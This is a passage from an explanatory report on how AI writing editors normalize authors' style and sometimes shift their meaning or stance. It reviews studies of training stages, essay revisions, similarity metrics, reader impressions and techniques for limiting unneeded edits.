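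Base models do have stylistic habits, however. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compared 13 models with human text on 24 stylistic features and found that every model, base models included, differed from people on at least 15. All of them began more sentences with "However" than people did. Tuned models were no closer to human style than base models, which conflicts with the results for Llama. But a model can differ from people by being repetitive, erratic or too polished, so the number of differences does not show which way it would pull an author's draft.

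### Comparisons of training stages

Some developers of open models publish a copy of the model after each stage of training, so researchers can separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of preference optimization. Most studies of these copies measure how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary.

In an early study of this kind, Robert Kirk and colleagues (2024) examined reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older method of preference optimization. They found that it reduced variety both among answers to one prompt and across answers to different prompts, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). The second finding is closer to leveling out, because a model editor receives a different draft from each author.

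Later studies disagree about which training stage strengthens the pull more. Karouzos and colleagues followed two versions of the open model Olmo 3: Think, which learned to reason at length from examples by two other models, and Instruct, which learned from a broader mix. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, counted the factual questions to which a model gave essentially the same answer all ten times. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked models to name things such as a tree or a tool in one word, and checked how often each model gave the answer most common among 105 models.

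| Study and model | Measure | Base model | After instruction tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Tülu 3 70B | Variety of meaning among poems | 45% | 21% | 11% |
| Karouzos and colleagues, Olmo 3 Think | Variety of meaning, relative to the base model | 100% | 38% | 34% |
| Karouzos and colleagues, Olmo 3 Instruct | Variety of meaning, relative to the base model | 100% | 62% | 39% |
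| Liu, Zephyr | Questions with ten matching answers | 0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Parikh, OLMo 3.1 32B | Share of most common answers | 23% | 54% | 58% |
| Parikh, Tülu 3 8B | Share of most common answers | 5% | 22% | 19% |

A lower figure means more uniform answers in the first three rows, but a higher figure means more uniform or more conventional answers in the last three.

Parikh concludes that instruction tuning causes most of the pull toward the mainstream, while Liu attributes it to DPO. Model size also matters. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible continuations at each point, in stories by OLMo 2. In the 7-billion-parameter model, instruction tuning cut it by 42% and DPO by 21%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, instruction tuning cut it by 15% and DPO by 26%.

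The disagreement matters less for model editors than it may seem. Base models often ramble instead of answering, which makes their output look varied, so part of the first drop in variety comes from the model learning to answer the question. Parikh checked this by measuring the probabilities that base models gave to a handful of candidate answers. The base models already ranked the most common answer first in 56 to 68% of categories, and instruction tuning did not raise that share. The last two columns are the relevant comparison for whether preference optimization adds to the effect, because both versions can follow a request.

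Those columns mostly support the claim, but the size of the effect varies greatly. Variety in Tülu's poems fell by almost half after DPO, and variety in Olmo 3 Instruct fell by more than a third. Olmo 3 Think changed little, probably because instruction tuning had left it little variety to lose. In Parikh's test, OLMo became slightly more conventional and the small Tülu model slightly less so. Liu also measured the uncertainty of the model's next-token predictions, which is closer to predictability than variety is. It fell from 1.18 to 1.06 after instruction tuning, then to 0.78 after DPO. But he found hardly any repeated answers from a fully trained Tülu model, and concluded that the effect depends on the training recipe.

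Narrower output is also not always worse. Automatic judges preferred the fully trained Olmo models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. Karouzos and colleagues cite work by Alexander Shypula and colleagues showing that preference-tuned models kept more diversity among high-quality outputs. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* adds that some models vary more than the texts they are supposed to imitate.

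Two of the results resemble what happens to edited stories. When Olmo 3 Think wrote 16 stories from one prompt, it told much the same story in different words. Compared with the base model's stories, the score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

The other concerns rare words. When Parikh asked 105 models to "pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity", an uncommon word. In just 14 of his 96 categories, the models' favorite answer was also the most common word among the answers given. "Serendipity" never appeared in 199 answers from the base version of OLMo 3.1 32B. It made up 14% of answers after instruction tuning, 7% after DPO, and 2% after a final round of reinforcement learning. In this case, preference optimization weakened a tendency that instruction tuning had introduced.

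### Other causes

"Serendipity" appeared in only 395 of the 2.15 million examples used for OLMo's instruction tuning. Other habits have a clearer source. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's many stories about a man named Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in the data used after the prediction stage. If developers train an editor on drafts paired with polished revisions, it could pick up the style of those revisions. If another model wrote them, its habits would pass to the editor without any rater having preferred them.

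Human-written examples can also make a model repetitive. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* trained a model on teachers' comments on essays, using instruction tuning without preference data. The model had a smaller vocabulary than the teachers and repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often. Questions appeared in 27% of the teachers' comments in the training data and in 41.5% of the model's. This overuse of something already typical is normalization in Baker's sense.

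Preference optimization may then strengthen or weaken such habits. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked several habits that Tülu 3 learned from its instruction-tuning examples. DPO and reinforcement learning sometimes increased and sometimes suppressed these habits, but did not generally remove them. The researchers found no rule that predicted which would happen.

The format of the prompt is another possible cause. A chatbot receives each message inside a *chat template*, a set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Yun, An and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Format* that these templates can reduce the diversity of a model's output. If a researcher gives a base model plain text and a tuned model a templated message, any difference in diversity may therefore come from the template, the training or both.

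Parikh also found that, of 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, 22 gave more conventional answers when they reasoned first. Reasoning about a draft might likewise lead an editor to replace an odd verb, though it might also lead the editor to infer that the author chose it deliberately.

Post-training doesn't necessarily make a model more conventional. DeepSeek v3.2 and the earlier v3-0324 share a base model, but Parikh found that v3.2's one-word answers were on average about a third as probable as v3-0324's, judged by other models' answers. The gap narrowed when both models were limited to their most likely answer, so the later training had mainly widened the range of answers v3.2 chose from.

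### An experiment that would decide

No published study appears to have given the same drafts to versions of one model from successive training stages and compared the edits. Researchers could do this with Olmo and Tülu, which are available after each stage, and could prepare the drafts as they would for a comparison of models with human editors.

The main test would compare the instruction-tuned model with the same model after DPO, using the same template and request. Researchers could have both versions edit the drafts and also measure the probability each assigns to the author's word and to a conventional replacement, as Parikh did for one-word answers. These probabilities would reveal a drop from 95% to 85% in the chance of keeping "sulked", which a single edit from each version would usually miss. Researchers could include the base model if they gave every version a few worked examples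 of light editing instead of an instruction.

If the version after DPO normalized more, the next task would be to find out why. Peng and colleagues propose a controlled test for their Mandarin phrase, in which researchers retrain a model from the same starting point and change only whether certain preference pairs contain the phrase. For editing, researchers could train several copies of one instruction-tuned model:

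- One copy would learn from ordinary preference data.
- Another would learn from a selection of the same data in which preferred answers are, on average, no more probable than rejected ones.
- A third would learn to imitate the preferred answers, without any comparison with the rejected ones.

Typicality bias would make the first copy normalize more than the second. If the third normalized as much as the first, the style of the preferred answers would be enough to explain the effect. Each copy should get the same amount of training, and researchers should repeat the procedure with different random seeds, since two runs on the same data can differ.

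Varying β would test the theory more sharply. In the illustration above, the odds of keeping "sulked" start at 4 to 1. They fall to 1.26 to 1 when α/β is 0.5 and to 0.4 to 1 when it is 1, so each increase of 0.5 divides the odds by about 3.2. If typicality bias is the cause, halving β should double the shift in the log odds, provided training runs long enough to approach the optimum.

Researchers could test the assumption about raters without training any models. They would show one group pairs of edits alone, and another group the same pairs beside the draft. If people choose "simmered" more often when they can't see that the author wrote "sulked", developers who collect judgments without showing the draft are rewarding normalization.

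## Does the edited text still say what the author meant?

An edit can change much of an author's wording without losing anything the author cared about, or change one word and reverse the point. *Fidelity to intent* is how far an edit does what the author asked and keeps what the author meant to keep. It has four parts:

- Scope is whether the edit stayed within the request.
- Meaning is what the text claims.
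- Stance is which side the author takes, and how firmly.
- Self-presentation is the impression the text gives of the person who wrote it.

Any of these can fail while the other three hold, as in these invented edits:

| What fails | Request | Draft | Edited version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Correct the spelling | My brother bought the kettle and it leeks. | The kettle that my brother bought leaks. |
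| Meaning | Rewrite this | The kettle leaks when it's full. | The kettle leaks when it's hot. |
| Stance | Rewrite this | This kettle is dangerous. | This kettle may be dangerous. |
| Self-presentation | Rewrite this | I couldn't get the thing to boil. | I was unable to bring the kettle to the boil. |

### Essays written with a chatbot

Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Some had to write without AI, and the rest could use a chatbot as much as they liked. The researchers then separated those who relied heavily on the chatbot to write the essay from those who used it mainly for information or advice.

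GPT-4o classified each essay as arguing that money leads to happiness, arguing that it does not, or staying neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher in relative terms among heavy users than among people who wrote alone. For example, a share of 30% would rise to about 51%. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were not significantly less satisfied with them.

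Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the generated essays failed to convey people's actual opinions. This may be true, but the trial can't establish it. Participants chose how heavily to use the chatbot, and those with no strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let it write for them. The questionnaire before the essay covered their attitudes to AI and writing habits, but not their views on money and happiness.

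One heavy user asked the chatbot for ideas, then told it to argue that people need some money for basic needs but that money alone can't make them happy. The essay was neutral, as requested. But the chatbot had already suggested that money matters less once people have met their basic needs, so the chatbot may have influenced the user's opinion as well as the prose.

People who used the chatbot only for advice wrote essays much like those of people who worked alone. But one such writer's draft mentioned laughing at a great joke with family as a pleasure that costs nothing, and said that in this sense money "is not needed for happiness". After two rounds of suggestions, the essay had lost the joke and described money as "not strictly necessary".

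### Eighty-six student essays

Abdulhai and colleagues tested editing more directly, using 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. They had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise the students' first drafts, with and without the expert's comments that the students had received. The students' own revisions show how they changed the same drafts.

The models replaced far more of the wording than the students did. The average divergence of 0.476 given earlier, on a scale where 1 means no words in common, was for Claude Haiku when asked for a general revision. GPT-5 mini's divergence was nearly three times the students', and many of its essays scored above 0.7.

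When the request was general, the models cut pronouns by 40 to 60% and increased adjectives by 57 to 90%, far larger changes than the students made. The edited essays also used more emotional words, both positive and negative, and relied more on statistics and logic and less on personal experience, so a student's account of why she likes driving could become a policy argument.

Abdulhai and colleagues report that large changes persisted even when they asked for "minimal" edits. In that condition, adjectives rose by 40 to 87%, in addition to the fall in pronouns described earlier. But their prompt was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which limits the essay's length but not the number of changes, so a model could rewrite every sentence and still follow the instruction. These figures are good evidence of what models do when they rewrite, but they don't show that models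 ignore a request for minimal edits.

The prompt "Revise this essay for grammar" is a better test of whether a model keeps to the edit it was asked for, and it produced much smaller changes. The researchers represented each essay as a point in a space where distance reflects difference in meaning, then measured how far revision moved it. With one method of placing the points, Gemini and GPT-5 mini moved the essays by about 0.04 and 0.05 under the grammar prompt, and by 0.24 to 0.35 under the rewrite prompt.

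The expert's comments explain part of what remained. On a different map, adding the comments to the grammar prompt raised Gemini's average shift from 0.012 to 0.033 and GPT-5 mini's from 0.013 to 0.042. An expert commenting on an argument asks for more than correct grammar, so a model given both had conflicting instructions.

Small average shifts can still include changes that an author would reject. One student argued that self-driving cars do more harm than good. The versions of the essay ended with different verdicts:

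| Version | Verdict on self-driving cars |
|---|---|
| Student's draft | "more of a hindrance to society than a help" |
| Student's own revision | The same sentence, unchanged |
| GPT-5 mini, asked to revise for grammar | "likely to be more of a hindrance than a help in the near term" |
| GPT-5 mini, asked to rewrite at a similar length | "serious trade-offs", with real benefits for certain groups |
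| GPT-5 mini, asked to revise | The risks outweigh the advantages, though the cars "hold some promise" |

The student's sentence had no grammatical error, so the grammar edit had no reason to change it. The edit changed the student's stance anyway and added a recommendation to continue careful testing of the cars, whereas the student wanted the time and energy spent on ordinary cars and on educating drivers. The rewrite went further and replaced the student's verdict with a balanced one.

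The rewrite also introduced a factual error. The student had correctly written that Nevada, Florida, Michigan, California and Washington, D.C., were testing the cars, but GPT-5 mini described all five as states.

Another edit changed the author's meaning more seriously. The essay opened with friends of the student's roommate being badly hurt when their car left a slippery road. GPT-5 mini's revision added "impaired driving judgment" as a partial cause of the crash, probably drawing on a later passage about tiredness, distraction and alcohol. The student had not blamed anyone, but a reader of the revision would think a real driver was partly at fault.

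Abdulhai and colleagues say the models frequently changed an essay's conclusion, and the changes tended to favor self-driving cars. They base this mainly on reading examples, which shows that such changes happen but not how often.

The last part of their work examines peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a large AI conference. A detection program classified 21% of the reviews as machine-written. For papers that had one review of each kind, the machine-written reviews averaged a score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for the human ones. They also commented less on clarity and more on reproducibility. These reviews were largely generated rather than edited, and nobody has the reviewers' own drafts, so they are weak evidence of whether an editor preserves what someone meant.

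### Why similarity scores seem to disagree

Two other studies appear to contradict Abdulhai and colleagues. Sourati and colleagues found that 87% of rewritten texts had a similarity above 0.95 to their originals, and concluded that the core meaning survived. Van Nuenen found average similarities of 0.90 for GPT-5.4, 0.85 for Claude and 0.84 for Gemini, and concluded that the models mainly changed the style.

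All three studies used *embedding models*, programs that convert a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector. Developers train these models so that texts with related content get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

It equals 1 when the vectors point in exactly the same direction. If both vectors have length 1, the distance between them follows from the similarity:

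distance = √(2 − 2 × similarity)

A similarity of 0.95 therefore corresponds to a distance of 0.32, and a similarity of 0.84 to a distance of 0.57. The shifts of 0.24 to 0.35 that Abdulhai and colleagues measured would correspond to similarities of about 0.97 to 0.94. Their two-dimensional maps leave out some of the movement, so the full similarities were probably lower. The numbers still do not conflict, but the researchers disagree about whether a shift of this size is large.

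Abdulhai and colleagues call the shifts large because the models moved the essays further than the students' own revisions did, and in a common direction rather than various ones. Edits can move many texts in the same direction even when each text stays close to its original.

Van Nuenen instead compared his scores with those of unrelated texts. Random pairs of stories had a similarity of 0.22, and pairs from the same source 0.28. Gemini's score of 0.84 is about four fifths of the way from a random pair to an exact copy. This is good evidence that the edited stories were still about the same events, but an edit could keep the events and change the narrator's pride in a decision to regret.

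Sourati and colleagues gave no score for unrelated texts, reasoning that each original serves as its own baseline. Without that score, their 0.95 is hard to interpret, because some embedding models give high scores even to texts with little in common. They also used OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, a different embedding model from van Nuenen's, so their 0.95 and his 0.84 are not on the same scale.

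The requests also differed. Sourati and colleagues mostly asked for rephrasing or better syntax and grammar, while Abdulhai and colleagues' requests ranged from correcting grammar to expanding the argument. An expanded essay ought to end up further from the original than a rephrased one.

### How a high score can hide a reversed claim

Changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a faithful paraphrase may replace almost every word. If an embedding model responds strongly to shared wording, it can score the reversed sentence as more similar to the original than the paraphrase is.

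Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a safety check from a working system of AI agents. The check was supposed to raise an alarm when a rewritten instruction no longer meant the same thing as the original, which it took to be the case if their similarity fell below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it missed all of them. One rewrite had a similarity of 0.96, although it changed an instruction to withhold a study drug from anyone with chest tightness into an instruction to administer it.

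The check did worst on reworded obligations, such as "must" becoming "should", and on changed quantities. Rewording an obligation changes the writer's stance, much as GPT-5 mini did when it inserted "likely" into the student's verdict. Scores ranged from 0.83 to almost 1 for the 56 altered instructions and from 0.87 to 0.99 for 15 faithful rewrites. With so much overlap, no threshold could have separated the two groups well.

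*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example from a different embedding model. Two versions of a long sentence about grants, one with "may be available" and the other with "may very well be available", had a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the versions raised the similarity to 0.98.

Embedding models are somewhat sensitive to such reversals. When Frias compared reversed sentences and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best of nine configurations ranked a paraphrase closer to the original than a reversal 79 to 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But he tested only ten pairs of each type, and he used instructions rather than essays. In ordinary editing, nobody controls for the number of shared words.

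A better embedding model might still miss changes of stance, depending on what its developers want it to treat as similar. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes training a model to place "I will probably go to school" close to "I will go to school" and far from "I will not go to school". That makes sense for detecting negation, but adding "probably" is an important change if the author meant to make a promise.

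The sensitivity to wording also weakens the evidence on the other side. If models give every essay the same polished vocabulary, the essays will move in the same direction on the map even if their arguments don't change. The common shift that Abdulhai and colleagues found could therefore be partly, or even mostly, stylistic. Their examples of changed verdicts are better evidence about meaning than their maps are.

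Similarity scores also measure self-presentation poorly. Sourati and colleagues show a story excerpt in which a captive strains against leather straps. When asked for an academic style, GPT-3.5 wrote that "limited torsional mobility of the torso remained". The rewrite preserves the fact that the captive can still twist from side to side, but the narrator no longer sounds frightened and now sounds like someone writing a laboratory report.

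Checking meaning properly requires someone to compare the original and edited texts claim by claim. Frias tried a program trained to judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, but it did little better than guessing on a new set of instructions. For now, the most dependable check is for the author to read the edited text.

### How readers misjudge the author

Readers judge a writer by the writing, so an edit can mislead them about the writer even if it keeps every claim. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues measured this with 1,501 writers in the UK in *Measuring and mitigating persona distortions from AI writing assistance* (2026). Each writer considered three political proposals, rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words.

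For each proposal, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote a new paragraph from the writer's rating, reasons or full paragraph. The writers could edit the result until it reflected their opinion. A separate group of 10,017 readers judged the human and AI-assisted paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved.

The readers' impressions changed on all 29 questions. These are some of the changes, with the first seven on a scale from 0 to 100:

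| Readers' impression | Effect of AI assistance |
|---|---|
| Informative | +22.7 |
| Optimistic | +9.5 |
| Clear | +9.0 |
| Confident | +7.4 |
| Friendly | +4.5 |
| Extreme in political opinion | +4.3 |
| Angry | −3.2 |
| More educated | odds multiplied by 5.3 |
| Higher income | odds multiplied by 4.4 |
| Native English speaker | odds multiplied by 4.1 |

Multiplying the odds by 4.1 would raise the share of writers whom readers take for native speakers from, say, 80% to about 94%. Readers' impressions of different writers also became more alike on 22 of the 29 questions. For instance, the standard deviation of perceived confidence fell from 24.1 to 20.5.

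These figures overstate the effect of editing, because in many cases the model wrote the paragraph from a rating or a list of reasons. Editing the writer's own paragraph changed readers' impressions about half as much. Across the 20 questions with a 0-to-100 scale, the average change was 5.9 points when the model improved the paragraph and 4.5 when it rewrote it, compared with 10.2 when the model had only the rating and 9.8 when it had the reasons.

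Editing that changes readers' impressions of a writer might make those impressions more accurate, since a hurried paragraph can make a knowledgeable person look ignorant. Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions with what the writers said about themselves and found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate overall.

The different tasks may explain why opinions became more extreme in Röttger and colleagues' study, while essays in Abdulhai and colleagues' trial were neutral. Röttger and colleagues gave the model a side to take and asked for an opinion paragraph, so it argued that side more strongly than the writer had. In the trial, people could ask the chatbot an open question about money and happiness, and it tended to offer several points of view. In both studies, the strength of the opinion could change without the author asking.

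Further experiments tested whether the altered impressions affected readers' behavior. In a game played for real money, 802 readers decided how much of 20 pence to entrust to the author of a paragraph. They gave AI-assisted authors 1.56 pence more on average. The advantage was 2.49 pence for paragraphs where AI had changed readers' impressions most, and 0.58 pence where it had changed them least. In another experiment, with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs were more persuasive, but only when the change in impressions was large. The models had written all these paragraphs from lists of reasons, so edited drafts might have a smaller effect.

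### Authors who want conventional prose

Many authors want their writing to become more conventional. Someone applying for a job in a second language may not want to keep an unusual phrase, especially if it came from translating too literally. A model serves that author's intent better by replacing the phrase with the expected one than by preserving it as part of their voice.

The best evidence of a benefit comes from the same experiment that found the distortions. Readers rated AI-assisted paragraphs as clearer, more relevant and much more informative, and they trusted the authors more. Writers welcomed these effects. Asked whether they were happy for AI to make their writing seem clearer, more informative or more relevant, they gave average answers of 80.8, 72.5 and 71.7 out of 100.

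Some of the gain in informativeness may not reflect the author's knowledge, because a model that received only a number for how much the writer agreed had to supply every reason itself. Assistance also doesn't always raise quality. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), writers who received generic AI suggestions used a good deal of the AI's text, but their writing was slightly worse than without assistance.

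Röttger and colleagues recruited a sample representative of UK adults, so their results don't measure the benefit to second-language writers specifically. But the effect on whether readers take an author for a native speaker could matter a great deal to these writers. If an employer or reviewer thinks less of an argument because of its English, hiding the author's first language may lead them to judge it more fairly. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that losing cues to identity can also protect authors from discrimination and surveillance.

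An edit that makes a second-language writer sound like a native speaker gives readers a less accurate impression of the writer, but it may be the impression the writer wants. The same edit gives readers a more accurate impression of a native speaker whose careless draft looked foreign. A study that measures the accuracy of readers' impressions therefore can't establish whether an edit matches the author's intent, or vice versa.

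Second-language writers also differ in what they want. Uluslu and colleagues' experiment showed that correction by human experts leaves most traces of a first language in place, while a full rewrite by a model removes most of them. A learner who asks an editor to "improve my English" might want something like the experts' edit, so that she avoids mistakes but still sounds like herself, or she might want the full rewrite, so that no reader can guess where she comes from.

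Higher ratings from readers do not necessarily lead to more job offers or accepted papers. Röttger and colleagues warn that employers may already distrust polished applications and look for other evidence of ability. The advantage of polished prose could shrink as more applicants gain it, and a second-language writer might then need it just to avoid standing out.

### Does satisfaction show that the edit served the author?

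In Röttger and colleagues' main study, writers preferred the AI-assisted paragraph to their own in 63.0% of cases, preferred their own in 15.7%, and had no preference in the rest. They had already written their own paragraph, so choosing the AI version saved them no work. In just over half of the cases where they preferred the AI version, or about a third of all cases, they said it reflected their opinion better.

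This evidence deserves weight because authors know more than anyone else about what they meant, and people often recognize a good statement of their opinion that they could not have written themselves. A researcher who counts every change to the draft as damage assumes that the draft already said what the author meant.

However, the same writers accepted some effects that they objected to when asked. They averaged 35.0 out of 100 on whether they were happy for AI to make their political opinions seem more extreme. Yet the paragraphs they endorsed did this, and they edited 23% of the AI-written paragraphs, mostly lightly. They may not have noticed the change, or they may have thought the gain in clarity was worth it.

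To find out which, Röttger and colleagues repeated the experiment with 669 new writers and warned some of them that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme. The warning had no reliable effect on how often they edited the text or preferred it. The researchers infer that ignorance is an unlikely explanation. But the warning was about a general tendency and didn't mark any sentence that had become stronger, so a writer could believe it and still not see the problem in their own paragraph.

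A third experiment gives some support for the idea that writers accept a less faithful edit when it is more impressive. The researchers generated several versions and automatically selected the one predicted to best match the strength of the writer's opinion. This roughly halved the increase in extremity, but writers preferred the AI version in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. Readers also found the selected paragraphs less clear and their authors less confident.

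Abdulhai and colleagues found a similar split among heavy users, who were about as satisfied as people who had written alone but said their essays were less in their own voice. A person can be content with an essay written for a paid study without believing it represents them, and might feel differently about a wedding speech.

An author's satisfaction is therefore reasonable evidence that an edit was useful overall, but weak evidence that it was faithful in any particular respect. Satisfaction also depends on what the author noticed. The student who called self-driving cars a hindrance might have been pleased with GPT-5 mini's smoother essay without noticing the words "in the near term".

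To test directly whether an edit preserves meaning, researchers would ask authors, before any editing, which claims they want to keep, how strongly they hold them and how they want to come across. Other people would then read only the edited text and answer the same questions about it. If an author had written down "self-driving cars do more harm than good" and readers of the edited essay answered "it depends", the edit would have failed, even if the author liked it.

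## Can a model editor be made to keep the author's words?

Careful instructions and limits on editing can prevent many of a model's unneeded changes, but they usually leave more errors in the text. Attempts to teach a model an author's style from samples have been much less successful.

### Asking for restraint

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to preserve the author's voice, which reduced the average change by about a third in van Nuenen's study. He suggests that such a request limits additions more than removals. This makes sense, because a model can avoid adding ornament by not writing any, but to keep an author's usual rate of "the", "of" and "I", it has to reproduce hundreds of small choices that hardly anyone thinks of as part of a voice. The wording of the prompt may also have contributed to this difference, since it asked the models to keep the author's "emotional tone", and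 the increase in emotion words was among the effects that shrank most.

The pattern has exceptions, though. With the same prompt, the models almost stopped removing contractions and clauses about actions and perceptions, but they kept adding hindsight phrases such as "looking back".

A request to preserve someone's voice leaves the model to work out what that voice consists of. A request for minimal edits says what the model may change, and researchers can check the result against corrections by human annotators. They use two measures:

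precision = changes that match the annotators' / all changes the model made

recall = changes that match the annotators' / all corrections the annotators made

Low precision is the usual sign of overcorrection. An editor that returned every text untouched would never overcorrect, but its recall would be zero.

*Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* compared several prompts on essays by English learners. The last column below, calculated from the other two, shows how many changes the model made that the annotators did not, for every 100 errors the annotators corrected.

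| Instructions to Claude Opus 4.6 | Precision | Recall | Other changes per 100 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix grammar and spelling | 57.6% | 51.1% | 38 |
| Make only minimal edits | 70.2% | 30.7% | 13 |
| Make only minimal edits, with eight worked examples | 66.1% | 40.6% | 21 |

Asking Claude for minimal edits prevented 25 unneeded changes for every 100 errors in the text, but Claude also missed 20 more errors. Many authors would accept that tradeoff, since a proofreader can catch a missed error later, while a lost phrase may go unnoticed. With worked examples, Claude made about half of the missed corrections but also eight more unneeded changes.

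More detailed prompts did better still. On a separate set of essays, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a precision of 53.3% with a plain request to fix errors and 82.3% with a prompt that listed what to fix and what to leave alone and included an example needing no change. The best single model trained for this task, which Staruch and colleagues built in 2025, has the same precision and catches only slightly more errors. Prompting can therefore now achieve nearly the same restraint as training a model.

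Part of Gemini's improvement came from correcting 15 sentences at a time. In another test, Gemini left 34% of sentences unchanged when it received them one at a time and about 50% when it received 120 together. The researchers suspect that a longer input leaves the model less attention for each sentence, but they did not test this. They also used unrelated sentences in random order, so the effect might differ for a continuous essay.

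### Limits that software can enforce

A model may still overstep a well-written instruction. Other methods limit the edits themselves, either while the model is writing or afterward.

*Precision–Recall Trade-off on the Inference Level for LLMs in Grammatical Error Correction* (Staruch and Graliński, 2026) illustrates the difference between cautious and liberal correction with a learner's phrase about solving a math problem "using vary ways". A cautious system changes "vary" to "various", while a liberal one also changes "ways" to "methods", although nothing was wrong with "ways".

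One way to filter out unnecessary changes is to keep only those a model makes consistently. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, had a model correct each sentence eight times with some randomness. A program split each version into edits, then applied only those that appeared in a minimum number of versions, usually six to eight in the tests below. The idea is that the model will repeat an obvious repair, such as adding a missing article, more often than a stylistic rewrite, which can take many forms.

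The table compares the model's single most likely correction with the result of voting.

| Model and text | Precision | Recall | Other changes per 100 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, learners' essays | 52.3% → 66.9% | 61.6% → 51.5% | 56 → 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, web text | 19.8% → 37.9% | 61.5% → 33.1% | 249 → 54 |
| Qwen3 8B, learners' essays | 54.8% → 73.8% | 62.9% → 53.7% | 52 → 19 |
| Qwen3 8B, web text | 36.0% → 42.0% | 53.5% → 46.8% | 95 → 65 |

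The web text contained far fewer errors than the essays, and precision was much lower on it. This supports the expectation that overcorrection harms a practised writer's prose more than a learner's. Both models are small, so leading chatbots may do better on either kind of text.

Voting might protect some unusual words. Suppose four of the eight versions change "sulked" to "simmered", three to "hissed" and one to "boiled". Every version has removed the author's verb, but no replacement has six votes, so the program keeps "sulked". Voting would not save "can't" if all eight versions changed it to "cannot". The method is therefore weakest against the changes a model makes most consistently, and training that makes a model's outputs more uniform would weaken it further.

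Staruch and Graliński's own method works while the model is writing. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every candidate a score. The program adjusts the scores of tokens that already appear in the prompt, which includes the draft:

new score = score / r if the score is positive, or score × r if it is negative

Developers call r the *repetition penalty* because they normally set it above 1 to stop a model repeating itself. A value below 1 favors the draft's own words. If the draft says "sulked", which scores 8.5, and "simmered" scores 9, the model writes "simmered". Setting r to 0.9 raises the score for "sulked" to about 9.4, so the model keeps it.

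Staruch and Graliński tested nine model setups in English, German and Ukrainian. In all 27 combinations, a combined score that weights precision more than recall was highest when r was below 1. The gains were largest for models not specially trained to make corrections. The best setting raised the precision of one such model, EuroLLM 22B, by 6 points in English and 12 in Ukrainian. Setting r above 1 had the reverse effect, and in one sentence it led a model to replace "criminal life" with "criminal lifestyle".

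The adjustment favors the author's errors as well as their choices, so recall (the share of errors the editor corrects) falls. It also favors a word from the draft everywhere in the text, not only where the author used it. Chatbot users usually can't change this setting, which is meant for people who run or program models.

Almost anyone can use tracked changes to accept or reject each edit separately. The chatbot does not need to mark its own changes, because a comparison program can check the edited version against the draft and mark every insertion and deletion. If the chatbot has changed "leeks" to "leaks" and "sulked" to "simmered", the author can accept the first change and reject the second.

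Some writing programs have a model propose individual edits from the start. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2024) describes one, InkSync, which reduced factual errors and made editing more accurate than an ordinary chat window did.

Marking each change, such as "may" becoming "will", could also help authors notice shifts in meaning that a general warning like the one Röttger and colleagues tested would not point out.

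Tracked changes work best when the edits are few and independent. If a model corrects a verb while merging three sentences and reordering their clauses, the author can hardly accept the correction without the new rhythm. If it changes a quarter of the words in a 244-word story, the author has about 60 changed words to judge.

### Repairing the text by hand

An author can also accept the model's text and then rewrite it. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* tested how well this works. The researchers registered their main hypotheses before collecting data. The 81 participants picked kinds of writing in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or a letter of apology. They wrote two pieces alone. For four others, they listed the details they wanted to include, then edited a draft that OpenAI's o4-mini wrote from the list.

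The researchers measured style with a program trained to place texts by the same author close together. These are the main results:

| Comparison | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Similarity to the participant's own unassisted writing, after editing compared with before | +0.55 |
| Similarity to model-written text, after editing compared with before | −0.41 |
| Edited text's similarity to the participant's own writing, compared with its similarity to model-written text | −1.43 |
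| Similarity between different participants' texts, edited compared with unassisted | +1.42 |
| Participants' ratings of how well the text represented their style, edited compared with unassisted | +0.01 |

Each participant's edits moved the text toward that participant's own style more than toward other participants' styles, so the edits did more than make the drafts sound human. Participants changed "cozy" to "comfortable" and "assistance" to "help", adopted British spelling, and added religious language to letters of condolence. One replaced "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" with "an amazing man".

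The edited texts were still much closer to the model's style than to their authors' own, and they were more alike than the texts people wrote alone. Yet participants thought the edited texts represented their style as well as the ones they wrote alone. They may have overlooked the remaining traces of the model, or noticed them and not minded. The program may also count features that people don't consider part of their style. Its scores correlated only weakly with the participants' ratings (0.24).

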